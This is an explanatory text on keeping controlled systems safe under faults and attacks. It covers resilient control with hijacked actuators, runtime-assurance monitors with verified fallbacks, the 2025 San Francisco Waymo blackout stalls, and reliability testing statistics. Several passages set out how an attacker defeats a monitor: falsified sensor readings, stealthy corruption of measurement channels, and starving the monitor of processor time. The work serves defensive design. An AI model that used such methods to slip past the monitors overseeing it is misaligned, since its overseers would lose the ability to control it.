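The wind in this example is weaker than the motor, but a hijacked motor may push as hard as the ones that still obey. Bouvier and Ornik call this a loss of control authority. Some actuators produce unwanted inputs anywhere in their full range. The controller cannot command them, but sensors on every actuator let it observe what they are doing. Earlier work on fault tolerance mostly considered actuators that lock in place or grow weaker. The model is

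$$\dot{x} = Ax + Bu + Cw.$$

The state *x* changes at the rate ẋ, and the matrix *A* describes how it changes without any input. The input *u* comes from the actuators still under control and affects the state through the matrix *B*, while the input *w* comes from the hijacked actuators and affects it through *C*.

A target is resiliently reachable if, for every possible *w*, the controller can bring the system there in finite time. The controller may base *u* on what the hijacked actuators have done so far, but not on what they will do next. The system is resilient if every target is resiliently reachable from every starting state.

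To test for resilience, Bouvier and Ornik first work out how much control remains after the controller has cancelled the unwanted input:

$$\mathcal{Z} = \{z : z - Cw \in B\mathcal{U} \text{ for every } w \in \mathcal{W}\}.$$

𝒰 and 𝒲 are the ranges of the obeying and hijacked actuators. If the obeying motor can contribute up to 1 m/s in either direction and the hijacked one up to 0.4 m/s, 𝒵 runs from −0.6 to 0.6 m/s. A theorem of Hájek reduces the game against an opponent to an ordinary control problem. It states that the hijacked system can reach a target against every *w* exactly when a system with no hijacked actuators and inputs limited to 𝒵 can reach it.

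If 𝒵 allows some push in every direction of the state space, the system is resilient exactly when all eigenvalues of *A* have a real part of zero. The eigenvalues describe how the system moves when left alone. If one has a positive real part, the system drifts away from equilibrium, and far enough out no limited push can bring it back. If one has a negative real part, the system is drawn back more strongly the further away it is, so it cannot reach distant targets. Bouvier and Ornik acknowledge that most systems fail this condition. Returning to equilibrium requires only that no real part is positive.

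Resilience also requires spare actuators. If a robot's motors are equally strong and all push along one line, the motors that still obey must outnumber the hijacked ones to overpower them. The robot therefore needs three motors to withstand one being hijacked and five to withstand two. The same numbers apply to exact position sensors under attack.

### How much slower the system becomes

A resilient system may still take too long to be useful. Bouvier, Xu and Ornik (2021), in *Quantitative Resilience of Linear Driftless Systems*, measured the loss by comparing two times. *T<sub>N</sub>* is the shortest time to a target when the controller commands every actuator. *T<sub>M</sub>* is the shortest time when the hijacked actuators do whatever delays arrival most. Quantitative resilience is the ratio for the worst target:

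$$r_q = \inf_{\text{targets}} \frac{T_N}{T_M}.$$

Suppose a robot's velocity is *u* + *w*, with *u* at most 1 m/s and *w* at most 0.4 m/s in size. When the controller commands both motors, the robot covers 7 m at 1.4 m/s, which takes 5 s. When the second motor is hijacked and opposes the first, the robot moves at 0.6 m/s and takes about 11.7 s. The ratio of the first time to the second is 0.43 for every distance. If *w* can reach 1 m/s, the ratio falls to zero and the guarantee no longer holds, because the controller can cancel the hijacked motor and hold the robot still but can't move it forward. If *w* can exceed 1 m/s, the attacker can push the robot into the road whatever the controller does.

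The calculation is this simple only for driftless systems, which stay where they are when nothing pushes them. For other linear systems, Bouvier and Ornik could only bound the ratio. They simulated three office rooms that start slightly too warm, with a worker opening the door and window of one room against the building's controller. Cooling normally takes 42.5 s, but it takes up to 110.5 s, or 2.6 times as long, when the worker interferes. Across all starting temperatures, their bound allows cooling to take up to six times as long. Bouvier and Ornik (2022) remark in *Quantitative Resilience of Linear Systems* that an excessive delay makes resilience useless in practice.

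The guarantee also depends on reading the hijacked actuator without delay. Suppose the controller is holding the robot still by cancelling a hijacked motor that pushes it backwards at 0.4 m/s, and the attacker reverses that motor. The robot now moves forwards at 0.8 m/s. If the reading arrives half a second late, the robot moves 0.4 m before the controller can react. If the attacker can also falsify the reading, the controller may push the wrong way indefinitely.

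Resilience also doesn't restrict the route a system takes to its target. A robot that can reach every target may have to cross the road to get to one of them. Bouvier and Ornik left avoiding dangerous places to future work, along with nonlinear systems, for which the proof of Hájek's theorem does not hold.

### A fighter jet that loses a control surface

In *Designing Resilient Linear Driftless Systems*, Bouvier and Ornik (2020) tested the idea on a fighter-jet model from the Swedish Defence Research Agency. The simplest version tracks how fast the jet rolls, pitches and yaws. Its four controls are the canards (small wings near the nose), two elevons (flaps on the main wings) and the rudder. For each possible loss, they calculated the smallest eigenvalue of *BB*ᵀ − *CC*ᵀ, which is positive when the surfaces still under control are stronger than the lost one in every direction.

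| Lost control | Smallest eigenvalue | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Canards | 0.51 | The two elevons together pitch the jet more strongly (2.55 against 1.65) |
| Right elevon | −8.5 | The left elevon can cancel the roll, but this adds more pitch than the canards can cancel |
| Left elevon | −8.5 | The same, with the sides exchanged |
| Rudder | −1.0 | The elevons together yaw the jet too weakly (0.56 against 0.88) |

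Only the loss of the canards is survivable. In that case, a controller that reads the canards' movements can bring the jet arbitrarily close to zero rotation. Bouvier and Ornik compared it with a conventional robust controller, which does not use those readings. They calculated that the robust controller could only guarantee ending within 5.9 rad/s of the target, although the jet started 1.7 rad/s away. The two calculations used somewhat different limits on the inputs, so the comparison only roughly indicates how much the readings help.

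These results assume a limit on the total energy of the inputs over the whole flight. Real control surfaces are instead limited in angle at each moment, and a hijacked one can stay at full deflection for as long as the attacker likes. Bouvier and Ornik named the energy limit as the most restrictive assumption of the work.

A larger model with twelve actuators includes thrust vectoring, which swivels the engine's exhaust. Thrust vectoring affects yaw about 65 times as strongly as the rudder, so the other actuators cannot overpower it. Restricting it to 1.4 percent of its range makes the jet resilient to the loss of any one actuator, provided the pilot keeps control of the main engine thrust, but the undamaged jet then takes much longer to manoeuvre.

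In their 2022 work, Bouvier and Ornik limited each input at every moment and used a model with nine states. The remaining actuators could again overpower any single lost actuator except thrust vectoring. But the eigenvalues of *A* did not meet the condition, so the jet was not resilient. Bouvier and Ornik calculated which nearby states it could still reach. In one case, a damaged elevon had set the jet rolling at 0.5 rad/s. A check in all nine dimensions did not confirm that the jet could recover within 0.2 s, although a plot of roll angle against roll rate had suggested it could.

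### Reaching safety when nobody knows the new dynamics

So far the controller has known *A*, *B* and *C*. After an aircraft loses part of a wing, the pilot has to pick an airport it can certainly reach, without a correct model of how it now flies. Ornik (2019), in *Guaranteed Reachability for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, proposed considering every set of dynamics that fits what is known after the damage and keeping only the states that are reachable under all of them:

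$$R^{\mathcal{G}}(T) = \bigcap_{(\hat f,\,\hat G)\ \text{consistent}} R^{\hat f,\hat G}(T).$$

Here *f̂* is a possible drift, *Ĝ* is a possible response to commands, and *R* is the set of states the system can reach at time *T* under that drift and response.

The controller knows two things. It knows how the vehicle drifts and responds at its present state, which it can learn by trying small commands for a short time. It also has upper limits, *L<sub>f</sub>* and *L<sub>G</sub>*, on how fast the drift and the response can change from one state to the next. Mathematicians call such limits Lipschitz bounds. Put the present state at zero. At a distance ‖*x*‖ from it, the vehicle can certainly still change its velocity from the known drift *f*(0), in any direction, by

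$$\frac{1}{\|G(0)^{-1}\|} - (L_f + L_G)\|x\|.$$

The first term is the push available now in the weakest direction. The second is the most that the unknown dynamics can take away.

For example, suppose a damaged robot has no drift at its current position and can drive at 1 m/s there. Its drift and its response can each worsen by at most 0.05 m/s per metre. Its guaranteed speed is 1 m/s at the start, 0.5 m/s after 5 m and zero after 10 m. It can certainly cover 5 m in about 7 s and 9 m in about 23 s, but it has no guarantee of ever covering 10 m.

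Without the Lipschitz bounds, the dynamics a centimetre away could be anything, and there would be no guarantee that the robot could reach any other point. The bounds may be loose, and Ornik suggests deriving them from physical laws and knowledge of the design. They don't hold where the dynamics change abruptly, such as at the edge of a patch of ice. The basic theory also assumes that the dynamics depend only on the state, so it must be modified to handle damage that changes over time, such as a growing crack.

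For every possible set of dynamics, there is a sequence of commands that reaches the target, but the sequence may differ from one set to another. The vehicle therefore has to keep learning its dynamics on the way. Ornik's proposed method for this assumes that the vehicle observes its own state perfectly.

Ornik's result also requires as many independent controls as state variables. Shafa and Ornik (2021), in *Reachability of Nonlinear Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, relaxed this requirement. They simulated a small drone that a collision had set spinning at 15 rad/s in roll and 10 rad/s in pitch, and found that it could stop both rotations within 0.25 s under any dynamics that fit the bounds. The result doesn't cover the drone's position or orientation at that point, because including them would break the theory's remaining assumptions. Showing that the drone will miss a crowd requires a set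 guaranteed to contain every state it could reach, which *On-The-Fly Control of Unknown Systems* (2020) computes from similar bounds.

### Barrier functions when sensors are faulty or under attack

The barrier rule limits the robot's speed according to its position, so a false position produces the wrong speed limit. Zhang and colleagues address this with a list of fault patterns, each a set of sensors that may fail or be attacked together. The designers know the list, but the controller has no direct indication of which pattern has occurred. In their example, a vehicle has two inertial sensors, a satellite receiver and a lidar (a laser scanner). The three patterns are attacks on the first inertial sensor, on the second, and on the satellite receiver and lidar together.

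For each pattern, the controller estimates the vehicle's state without the sensors in that pattern. Each estimate gives a barrier inequality, and the controller looks for a command that satisfies all of them. If the true pattern is one of those considered, at least one estimate is free of false readings, and any command the controller finds is safe according to that estimate.

Sometimes no command satisfies every inequality. For example, if a robot had to stay between a wall at 0 m and a road at 10 m, and two estimates put it at 0.1 m and 9.9 m, one inequality could require it to move forwards and the other to reverse. The controller then compares each estimate with a third one that leaves out the sensors of both patterns, and drops an estimate that differs too much from it. This works only if the vehicle can still work out its state without the sensors of any two patterns, which is similar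 to the requirement for recovering a state from corrupted sensors.

Zhang and colleagues simulated a wheeled robot with two sensors for each horizontal coordinate. An attacker added 2 to one reading, while the edge of the safe set was only 0.1 from the goal. A conventional controller, which diagnosed the fault before correcting for it, identified the false sensor too late, and the robot left the safe set. The robot with the barrier functions stayed inside and reached its goal. The simulation assumed that the robot always knew its exact heading. Because the sensors are noisy, the proof gives only a minimum probability of staying safe for a limited time, and this minimum shrinks exponentially as the time grows.

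The same approach works for actuators, with one inequality for each combination of actuators that may fail. But Zhang and colleagues assume that a failed actuator produces no output, so their guarantee would not cover the Nauka thrusters.

The weakest assumption is that the list includes every combination of sensors an attacker might corrupt. If an attacker corrupts the first inertial sensor and the satellite receiver, a combination not on the list, each of the three estimates uses at least one corrupted sensor. If the attacker also makes the false readings agree well enough, the vehicle can satisfy every inequality while it drives into the road.

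Adding the missing combination to the list does not solve the problem, because the proof requires that no two combinations on the list share a sensor. Four sensors can fail in 15 combinations, but such a list can include at most four of those. For accidental faults, designers can often justify a short list by tracing common causes of failure, but an attacker who knows the list can look for a combination they left out.

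## Runtime assurance with a monitor and a safe fallback

In May 2016, a student pilot fainted during a hard turn in an F-16 over Arizona, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The jet's Auto GCAS system detected that it was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the desert. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) use the incident to introduce runtime assurance, a design in which a monitor hands control from an untrusted controller to a verified fallback. The untrusted controller in this case was the pilot, but it can also be a neural network that nobody knows how to verify.

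### An untrusted controller, a fallback and a switch

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Seto, Sha and other engineers developed in the 1990s. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, wanted factories to be able to install new control software without stopping production. Voting among three computers doesn't allow this. If engineers upgrade one computer, the other two outvote it, and if they upgrade two, a bug in the new version brings down the system. Simplex instead has three parts:

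- an untrusted controller, which normally chooses the commands;
- a fallback, which is a simpler controller that engineers have verified;
- a monitor, which decides in every control cycle which of the two controls the motors.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with two sorting programs, one fast but unverified and the other slow but verified. A small verified program lets the fast one rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, and then checks that they are in order. If they are not, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow one sorts them instead. The result is always correctly sorted, whatever the fast program does.

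A monitor usually can't check a driving command in this way, because nobody knows the one correct command. But it only has to check that the fallback could still rescue the system afterwards. Call a state recoverable if the fallback, starting from there, keeps the system in its safe set for ever. The safety argument then runs as follows:

1. The system starts in a recoverable state.
2. In each cycle, the monitor works out every state the system could reach before the fallback could next take over. If all of them are recoverable, the untrusted controller keeps control, and the next state is recoverable.
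3. Otherwise the fallback takes over. Since the present state is recoverable, the fallback keeps the system safe, and every state along the way is recoverable too.
4. Each cycle therefore begins in a recoverable state if the previous one did, so the system never leaves its safe set.

The argument assumes nothing about the untrusted controller except that its commands pass through motors and brakes with known limits. It therefore covers programming mistakes, badly trained networks and malicious code, including kinds nobody has thought of. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the proof gets no harder as the controller becomes more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat it when they change the controller. At demonstrations, Sha and colleagues let the audience insert any bugs into a program balancing a pendulum upright. They reported that these changes could improve the control but never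 degrade it.

The fallback does not need to be verified in advance if the monitor checks each plan the fallback produces. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor that stores a plan it has already checked will keep the system safe indefinitely, such as braking to a standstill and staying there. The monitor replaces this plan only with another that passes the same check. If a new plan fails the check or arrives late, the monitor carries out the stored one. In the paper's simulations, neural networks steering F-16s caused a collision when they flew without the monitor. With it, 15 aircraft crossed a circle while staying 1,500 feet apart.

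Mehmood and colleagues add that safety on its own is trivial to achieve, because a monitor can reject every new plan. For example, it could keep a delivery robot off the road by never letting it leave its depot. A useful monitor must also let the untrusted controller act as long as the system can recover from its commands.

### Where the robot has to brake

Suppose the delivery robot is carrying a heavy load, so that full braking slows it by only 1 m/s every second. At its top speed of 2 m/s it needs 2 m to stop. If half a second passes between the monitor's decision and full braking, it covers another 1 m first. The road begins at 10 m, so the monitor must switch to the fallback by

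$$10 - 2 \times 0.5 - \frac{2^2}{2 \times 1} = 7 \text{ m}.$$

If the position reading may be wrong by up to 0.5 m, the robot could be at 7 m when the reading is 6.5 m, so the monitor must switch at a reading of 6.5 m.

A slower robot can go further before the monitor must switch to the fallback, but the monitor has to allow for whatever the untrusted controller might do during the delay. At a steady 1 m/s, the robot would need 1 m to stop, including the distance it travels during the delay, so the monitor could wait until the robot reaches 9 m. If the controller can also accelerate the robot by 1 m/s every second, the robot may be moving at 1.5 m/s when braking starts. The total stopping distance is then 1.75 m, so the monitor must switch by 8.25 m.

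Now suppose an attacker subtracts 3 m from every position reading. When the reading reaches 6.5 m, the robot is actually at 9.5 m. If it is moving at full speed, it stops 2.5 m into the road, even though the monitor, the fallback and the brakes all worked as designed.

The guarantee therefore holds only if the monitor has access to the true state, the switch happens in time, and the fallback is safe from the state in which it takes over.

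### Switching in time

A common way to allow for delay is to shrink the set of recoverable states by the furthest the system can move in one time step, as *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes. The robot's extra metre serves the same purpose. But the calculation assumes that the monitor runs in every cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) gives the example of an operating-system fault that crashes the monitor or the fallback, after which the guarantee no longer holds. If the monitor freezes for one second while the robot is moving at 2 m/s, the robot travels 2 m unmonitored.

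An attacker who takes over the untrusted controller may also try to stop the monitor, for example by using up the processor time they share. Sha lists protection from the untrusted software among the things engineers must verify, along with the timing and the fallback itself. *S3A* (2012) describes running the monitor and the fallback on a separate chip to provide this protection. This isolation does not help if the separate chip reads the same falsified sensor data.

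### What a monitor can know under attack

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, by Yasser Al-Eryani, shows under what conditions a monitor can prevent overload in a mobile network even if an attacker controls some of the monitor's measurements. A learned controller shifts load between cells, the areas that individual base stations serve. Some measurements come from customers' phones, which an attacker can cheaply buy or infect. Others come from counters inside the base stations, and the analysis assumes these counters are trustworthy.

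Al-Eryani proved an exact condition for the case without measurement noise or reaction delay. Suppose the attacker can write any values on up to *q* measurement channels, and the monitor never interrupts the controller while the network is comfortably within its limits. The monitor can then guarantee safety exactly when the safety-relevant quantity can still be worked out after removing any 2*q* channels:

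$$\text{for every set } \Gamma \text{ of } 2q \text{ channels: same readings outside } \Gamma \;\Rightarrow\; Hx = Hx'.$$

Here *x* and *x*′ are any two possible states, and the readings are those the two states would produce over time without an attack. The matrix *H* selects the quantities that matter for safety, such as the load in one cell. If *H* keeps the whole state, the condition is sparse observability, which determines whether a system can recover its state from corrupted sensors.

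To see why the condition is necessary, suppose that a dangerous rise in load adds 1 to the readings on four channels and changes nothing else. The attacker controls two channels. Two histories then fit the same readings:

- The load has risen. The attacker controls channels 1 and 2 and subtracts 1 from each, so the four channels show 0, 0, 1 and 1.
- The load has not risen. The attacker controls channels 3 and 4 and adds 1 to each, so the four channels show 0, 0, 1 and 1.

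If the monitor does not override the controller in the second history, it also does not in the first, where the network then overloads. No algorithm can tell the two histories apart, as with the robot's two conflicting position sensors. Reducing the noise would not help, since this example has none.

In a simulated ring of six cells, with six channels from phones and two trusted counters, the monitor could tolerate one corrupted channel. When Al-Eryani let the attacker corrupt two, the true load deviation passed the overload level of 1 at step 16 and reached 52.9. The monitor's estimate kept shrinking because it was based on the harmless explanation, so the monitor never handed over to the fallback in 30 steps.

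This attack requires a very accurate model of the network. When the attacker's model was off by 1 percent, the cancellation left traces that revealed the attack in 92 percent of trials, compared with 76 percent when it was off by 0.5 percent. The untrusted controller must also be able to push the network into the hidden state, which was impossible in 5 of the 14 configurations that Al-Eryani tested. These obstacles make the attack harder, but an operator who relies on the attacker's ignorance no longer has a worst-case guarantee.

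### Asking for less information, or adding trusted sensors

A monitor needs only the information that its safety condition depends on. The delivery robot's monitor needs the distance to the road but not the robot's sideways position on the pavement. On the six-cell ring, the monitor could tolerate one corrupted channel if no cell was allowed to be overloaded, two if only one particular cell mattered, and three if only the total load mattered. An attacker may be able to hide a shift of load from one cell to another, but that shift doesn't change the total.

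Using the total load raised the tolerable number in 78 percent of 32 simulated networks, but it made no difference in any network whose cells formed a one-way chain. A monitor that protects only the total load also gives a weaker guarantee, because one neighbourhood may lose its service while the network as a whole has spare capacity.

Trusted measurements can help much more. With a third trusted counter, the monitor could tolerate two corrupted channels if the attacker might have taken over any of them, including the counters. If the attacker could corrupt only the phone channels, the monitor could tolerate the corruption of all six, because the three counters determine the state without the phones. With two counters, the monitor still needed some phone data and could still tolerate only one corrupted channel. For the robot, the separately wired kerb sensor would serve the same purpose as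 the trusted counters.

The positions of the counters also matter. In one comparison, two counters in adjacent cells tolerated two corrupted channels, while two on opposite sides of the ring tolerated only one. Al-Eryani warns that another network could reverse this result, so operators have to calculate the best positions for their own network.

That calculation is also sensitive to small errors in the model. When Al-Eryani estimated the ring's model from simulated data, an error of about 0.14 percent raised the calculated number of tolerable channels from one to three. The error made hidden changes look faintly visible, although no real sensor would detect them. Counting a change as visible only if it affects the readings by more than a stated minimum avoids this problem.

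All these figures come from a simplified linear model, and most of them from the one small ring, so the mechanisms are better established than the figures. The proof also assumes that the attacker uses the same channels throughout, and an attacker who switches channels can defeat systems that pass the test.

### Safety against availability

The condition applies to monitors that never interrupt a system which is well within its limits. A more cautious monitor can do without it. It considers every state that fits the readings and hands over as soon as any of them reaches a trigger level. Without noise, the true state is always among them, so the monitor cannot miss a real danger. Al-Eryani compared five monitors under the same attack on the six-cell ring, where a deviation of 1 means overload:

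| Monitor's rule | Hands over at | Largest deviation | Stays safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow one explanation, which the attacker selects | Never | 52.9 | No |
| Follow the best single fit to all readings | Step 14 | 0.77 | Yes |
| Hand over as soon as the explanations disagree | Step 5 | 0.23 | Yes |
| Hand over once any explanation reaches the trigger level | Step 13 | 0.58 | Yes |
| The same, but without projecting older readings forward to the present | Step 18 | 18.5 | No |

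The best single fit withstood this attack, but no proof covers it. The last monitor estimated the state from a series of past readings and treated the estimate as current, so it acted too late and failed.

The cautious monitor gains safety but reduces availability, the share of time in which the untrusted controller can run. An attacker can trigger the fallback at will by pushing the system to the trigger level along a direction the monitor can't resolve. The robot that brakes whenever either of its two position readings reaches the threshold has the same weakness.

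Noise makes the trade worse, because more states then fit the readings. Let *v̄* be a limit on the total noise in the readings that the monitor uses. Suppose the controller should be free to work up to a level *τ*₀, and the monitor hands over at a higher level *τ*. Al-Eryani proved that the cautious monitor never interrupts below *τ*₀ exactly when

$$\gamma \ge \frac{2\bar v}{\tau - \tau_0}.$$

Here *γ* measures how strongly the readings respond to a change in the safety-relevant quantity after removing the worst 2*q* channels. In one of the simulated configurations, *γ* was 0.913, *τ* was 0.3 and *τ*₀ was 0.2, so the monitor could tolerate noise of up to about 0.046 without interrupting a healthy system. With more noise it stays safe but may cause unnecessary interruptions. If *γ* is zero, the monitor cannot distinguish some harmless states from dangerous ones, and the fallback may have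 to run permanently. If the noise is unbounded, even safety holds only with some probability.

A system may also fail even when every reading is accurate. In another simulation, the attacker's phones placed real extra calls in one cell. The monitor detected the load and correctly switched to the fallback. The fallback could handle two extra calls per period but was too weak to prevent overload at five.

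### When stopping is itself unsafe

For a robot on a pavement, the fallback is to stop. Mehmood and colleagues note that where stopping counts as safe, remaining stopped is safe too, which makes the proof easy. An aeroplane can't stop in flight, so they suggest having a group of aircraft fly in non-intersecting circles until a person can intervene. A delivery robot halfway over a pedestrian crossing can't safely stop either. Its fallback has to finish the crossing or turn back, and before the robot leaves the kerb, the monitor must check that one of these will remain possible.

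On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes wait for a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But the power cut also caused a surge of confirmation requests, and the assistants fell behind. Fortune (2025) described videos of cars stopped in the middle of junctions while other drivers swerved around them.

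Waymo (2026) gave the fullest account in a filing to the state regulator. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area. By the regulator's definition, they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in which the car could not proceed without outside help. Waymo said some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Requests began to far exceed their usual number at about 5 pm, and the company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

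*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the effects on other people. It identifies 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Others blocked fire crews on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation itself. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent most of the time on hold, including during one 53-minute call.

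SFMTA acknowledged that it can't use its records to fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. It also expects that many incidents went unreported because staff had more urgent work. The backlog of requests doesn't explain every incident, since firefighters had to move a Waymo car at the substation at about 2:20 pm, more than two hours before requests surged. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service, because refusing new passengers doesn't clear the cars already standing in the road.

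Waiting for advice is a sensible precaution for one car at a dark junction, but not when one event makes hundreds of cars ask the same assistants for help at once. Suppose that 20 assistants each answer one request a minute and 25 requests arrive every minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait another seven and a half minutes. Analysing one car on its own would not reveal that the power cut was a common cause of these requests.

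Nobody outside Waymo can calculate the real queue. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported that Waymo apologised for the disruption at a public hearing in March 2026 but declined to disclose how many cars each assistant serves or how long its cars had blocked traffic. SFCTA counted at least 63 cases in which people had to retrieve a car. It also wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but that figure matches Waymo's count of stops. Many of the 829 cars must have stopped more than once.

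The trade-off between safety and availability is different on a public road because a loss of availability can endanger people outside the system. A car that stops needlessly in a traffic lane can delay an ambulance, whereas a needless switch to the fallback in the mobile network reduces efficiency somewhat. An attacker who can trigger such stops in many cars at once could block a city's streets, even if every car stayed within the states defined as safe in its own analysis.

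Mehmood and colleagues give the example of a driverless car whose fallback is to steer to the side of the road before stopping. Waymo directed its fleet to pull over and park during the power cut, but only after the streets were already congested. It has since introduced an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that its cars send fewer requests. In its filing, Waymo argued that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for the regulator to address. SFMTA asked the regulator to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and joint exercises to test them.

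Waymo's changes mainly address power cuts, but other events can also stop many cars at once. In July 2026, the mayor called for statewide standards for major events and emergencies after Waymo cars contributed to gridlock during the Fourth of July celebrations (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). In November, Campbell reported that the company had suspended its service again, this time because several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (*Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

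## What failure-free testing can show about random failures

The operator of a robotaxi can count its crashes, even though nobody can list every event that might cause one. If crashes arise in a regular enough way, the count supports a statistical guarantee, which is a bound on how often something goes wrong. The simplest case is a long run of tests without a failure.

### The rule of three

Suppose the delivery robot's brake has engaged in all of *n* tests. If it fails with probability *p* each time, independently of the other times, the probability of such a run is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To state a bound with 95 percent confidence, engineers rule out every *p* that would have given the run a probability below 5 percent. The largest *p* that remains satisfies

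$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A run of 300 tests without a failure supports a failure probability of at most about 1 in 100. Lowering this bound tenfold takes ten times as many tests, so a bound of about 1 in 1,000 requires 3,000 successes.

If one test fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and engineers need 4,740 tests instead of 3,000 to support a bound of 1 in 1,000. They have to choose between the two plans before testing starts. If they plan 3,000 tests but extend the series to 4,740 whenever exactly one fails, a brake with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 7.6 percent chance of passing instead of 5 percent.

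As with the robot's measured stops, the 95 percent describes the test procedure, not the chance that a particular brake is good enough. Suppose a supplier submits 1,000 brake designs, all of which fail slightly more often than once in 1,000 times. After 3,000 tests of each design, almost 50 of them will not have failed. The engineers can then claim with 95 percent confidence that each of these designs fails at most once in 1,000 times, even though all of them fail more often than that.

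### Ten billion hours

Some systems have to be far more reliable than this brake. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered aircraft control software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Software does not wear out, and a given program is either right or wrong for each input. Its failures appear random only because the inputs from its surroundings are random.

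A system that just meets this target fails once in about 10 billion hours on average. Testing more copies at once shortens the wait for the first failure:

| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

These times understate the testing needed, because a single failure gives little information about the rate. By the rule of three, engineers need 30 billion failure-free hours to be 95 percent confident that the rate is at most one failure per 10 billion hours. Running 10,000 copies at once, they would need about 342 years. According to Butler and Finelli, such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

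Testing can work for a system that acts rarely, if each test is quick. Suppose a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second. If the program just meets the same target, its first failure would take about 16 months of testing to appear. But flight control software processes ten or more inputs a second, so testers cannot compress years of flight in this way.

### Extrapolating from bugs already fixed

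Reliability growth models appear to offer a quicker way to estimate a program's failure rate. Programmers test the program until it fails, fix the bug and test again. The model fits a curve to the falling failure rate and extends it to the latest version.

Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. On the fitted curve, each further fix divides that probability by about four. At ten inputs a second, the one-in-a-billion target requires a probability of about 3 × 10<sup>−15</sup> per input, which the curve reaches after 23 fixes.

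Programmers can fix a bug only after it has caused a failure. The 23rd bug would cause one about once in 10<sup>14</sup> inputs, so finding it would take 340,000 years. Across the six programs, finding the last bug would take from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even if the curve remained accurate down to the lowest failure rates.

Growth models work better for frequent events. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) fitted several of them to 51 months of Waymo's test data, which included 528 occasions when a human driver took over. Once corrected for their past errors, most of the models predicted a median distance of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next takeover. Such forecasts help with planning tests. But if the latest software update makes the car much more dangerous, the forecast does not change until the next failure, which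 is too late when the failures are deaths.

### Miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, applied the rule of three to cars. In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Suppose a company wants to show with 95 percent confidence that its driverless cars are no deadlier. Treating each mile as one test, it must drive

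$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 1.09\times 10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would need about 12.5 years.

Measuring the death rate takes much longer than bounding it. To estimate a rate near that of human drivers within 20 percent, the company would have to observe about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years.

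Reported injuries were about 70 times as frequent as deaths, so fewer than 4 million injury-free miles would support the corresponding claim about injuries. However, no real fleet is likely to drive that far without a crash that injures someone. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish the cars' safety before they went on sale.

### What prior belief contributes

A company usually knows something about its car before road testing starts. It may have run simulations or verified a simple fallback that stops the car. Bayesian inference can take this knowledge into account by starting from a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updating it with the test results. But few people can justify a complete distribution, and when tests produce few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior's shape.

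Zhao and colleagues therefore use conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only a partial belief. The assessor states a probability *θ* that the death rate is no higher than some strict goal *ε*. Many priors fit this statement, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest final confidence that the death rate is no higher than *p*.

If nobody dies during testing, this least favourable prior allows only two rates. It gives probability *θ* to a rate of exactly *ε*, the worst that still meets the goal. It gives the remaining probability to a rate just above *p*, the best that still makes the claim false. By Bayes' theorem, the confidence after *n* miles is

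$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

In their example, *p* is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and *ε* is a hundred times lower. Suppose the assessor is 90 percent confident that the car meets the stricter goal, and the fleet then drives 69 million miles without a death. A car that just meets the goal would do so with probability about 0.99, and a car as deadly as a human driver with probability 0.47. Multiplying these by the prior probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 gives about 0.893 and 0.047. The first number is 95 percent of the total, so the assessor is now 95 percent confident in the claim.

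Solving for *n* at 95 percent confidence gives

$$n \approx \frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{19(1-\theta)}{\theta}.$$

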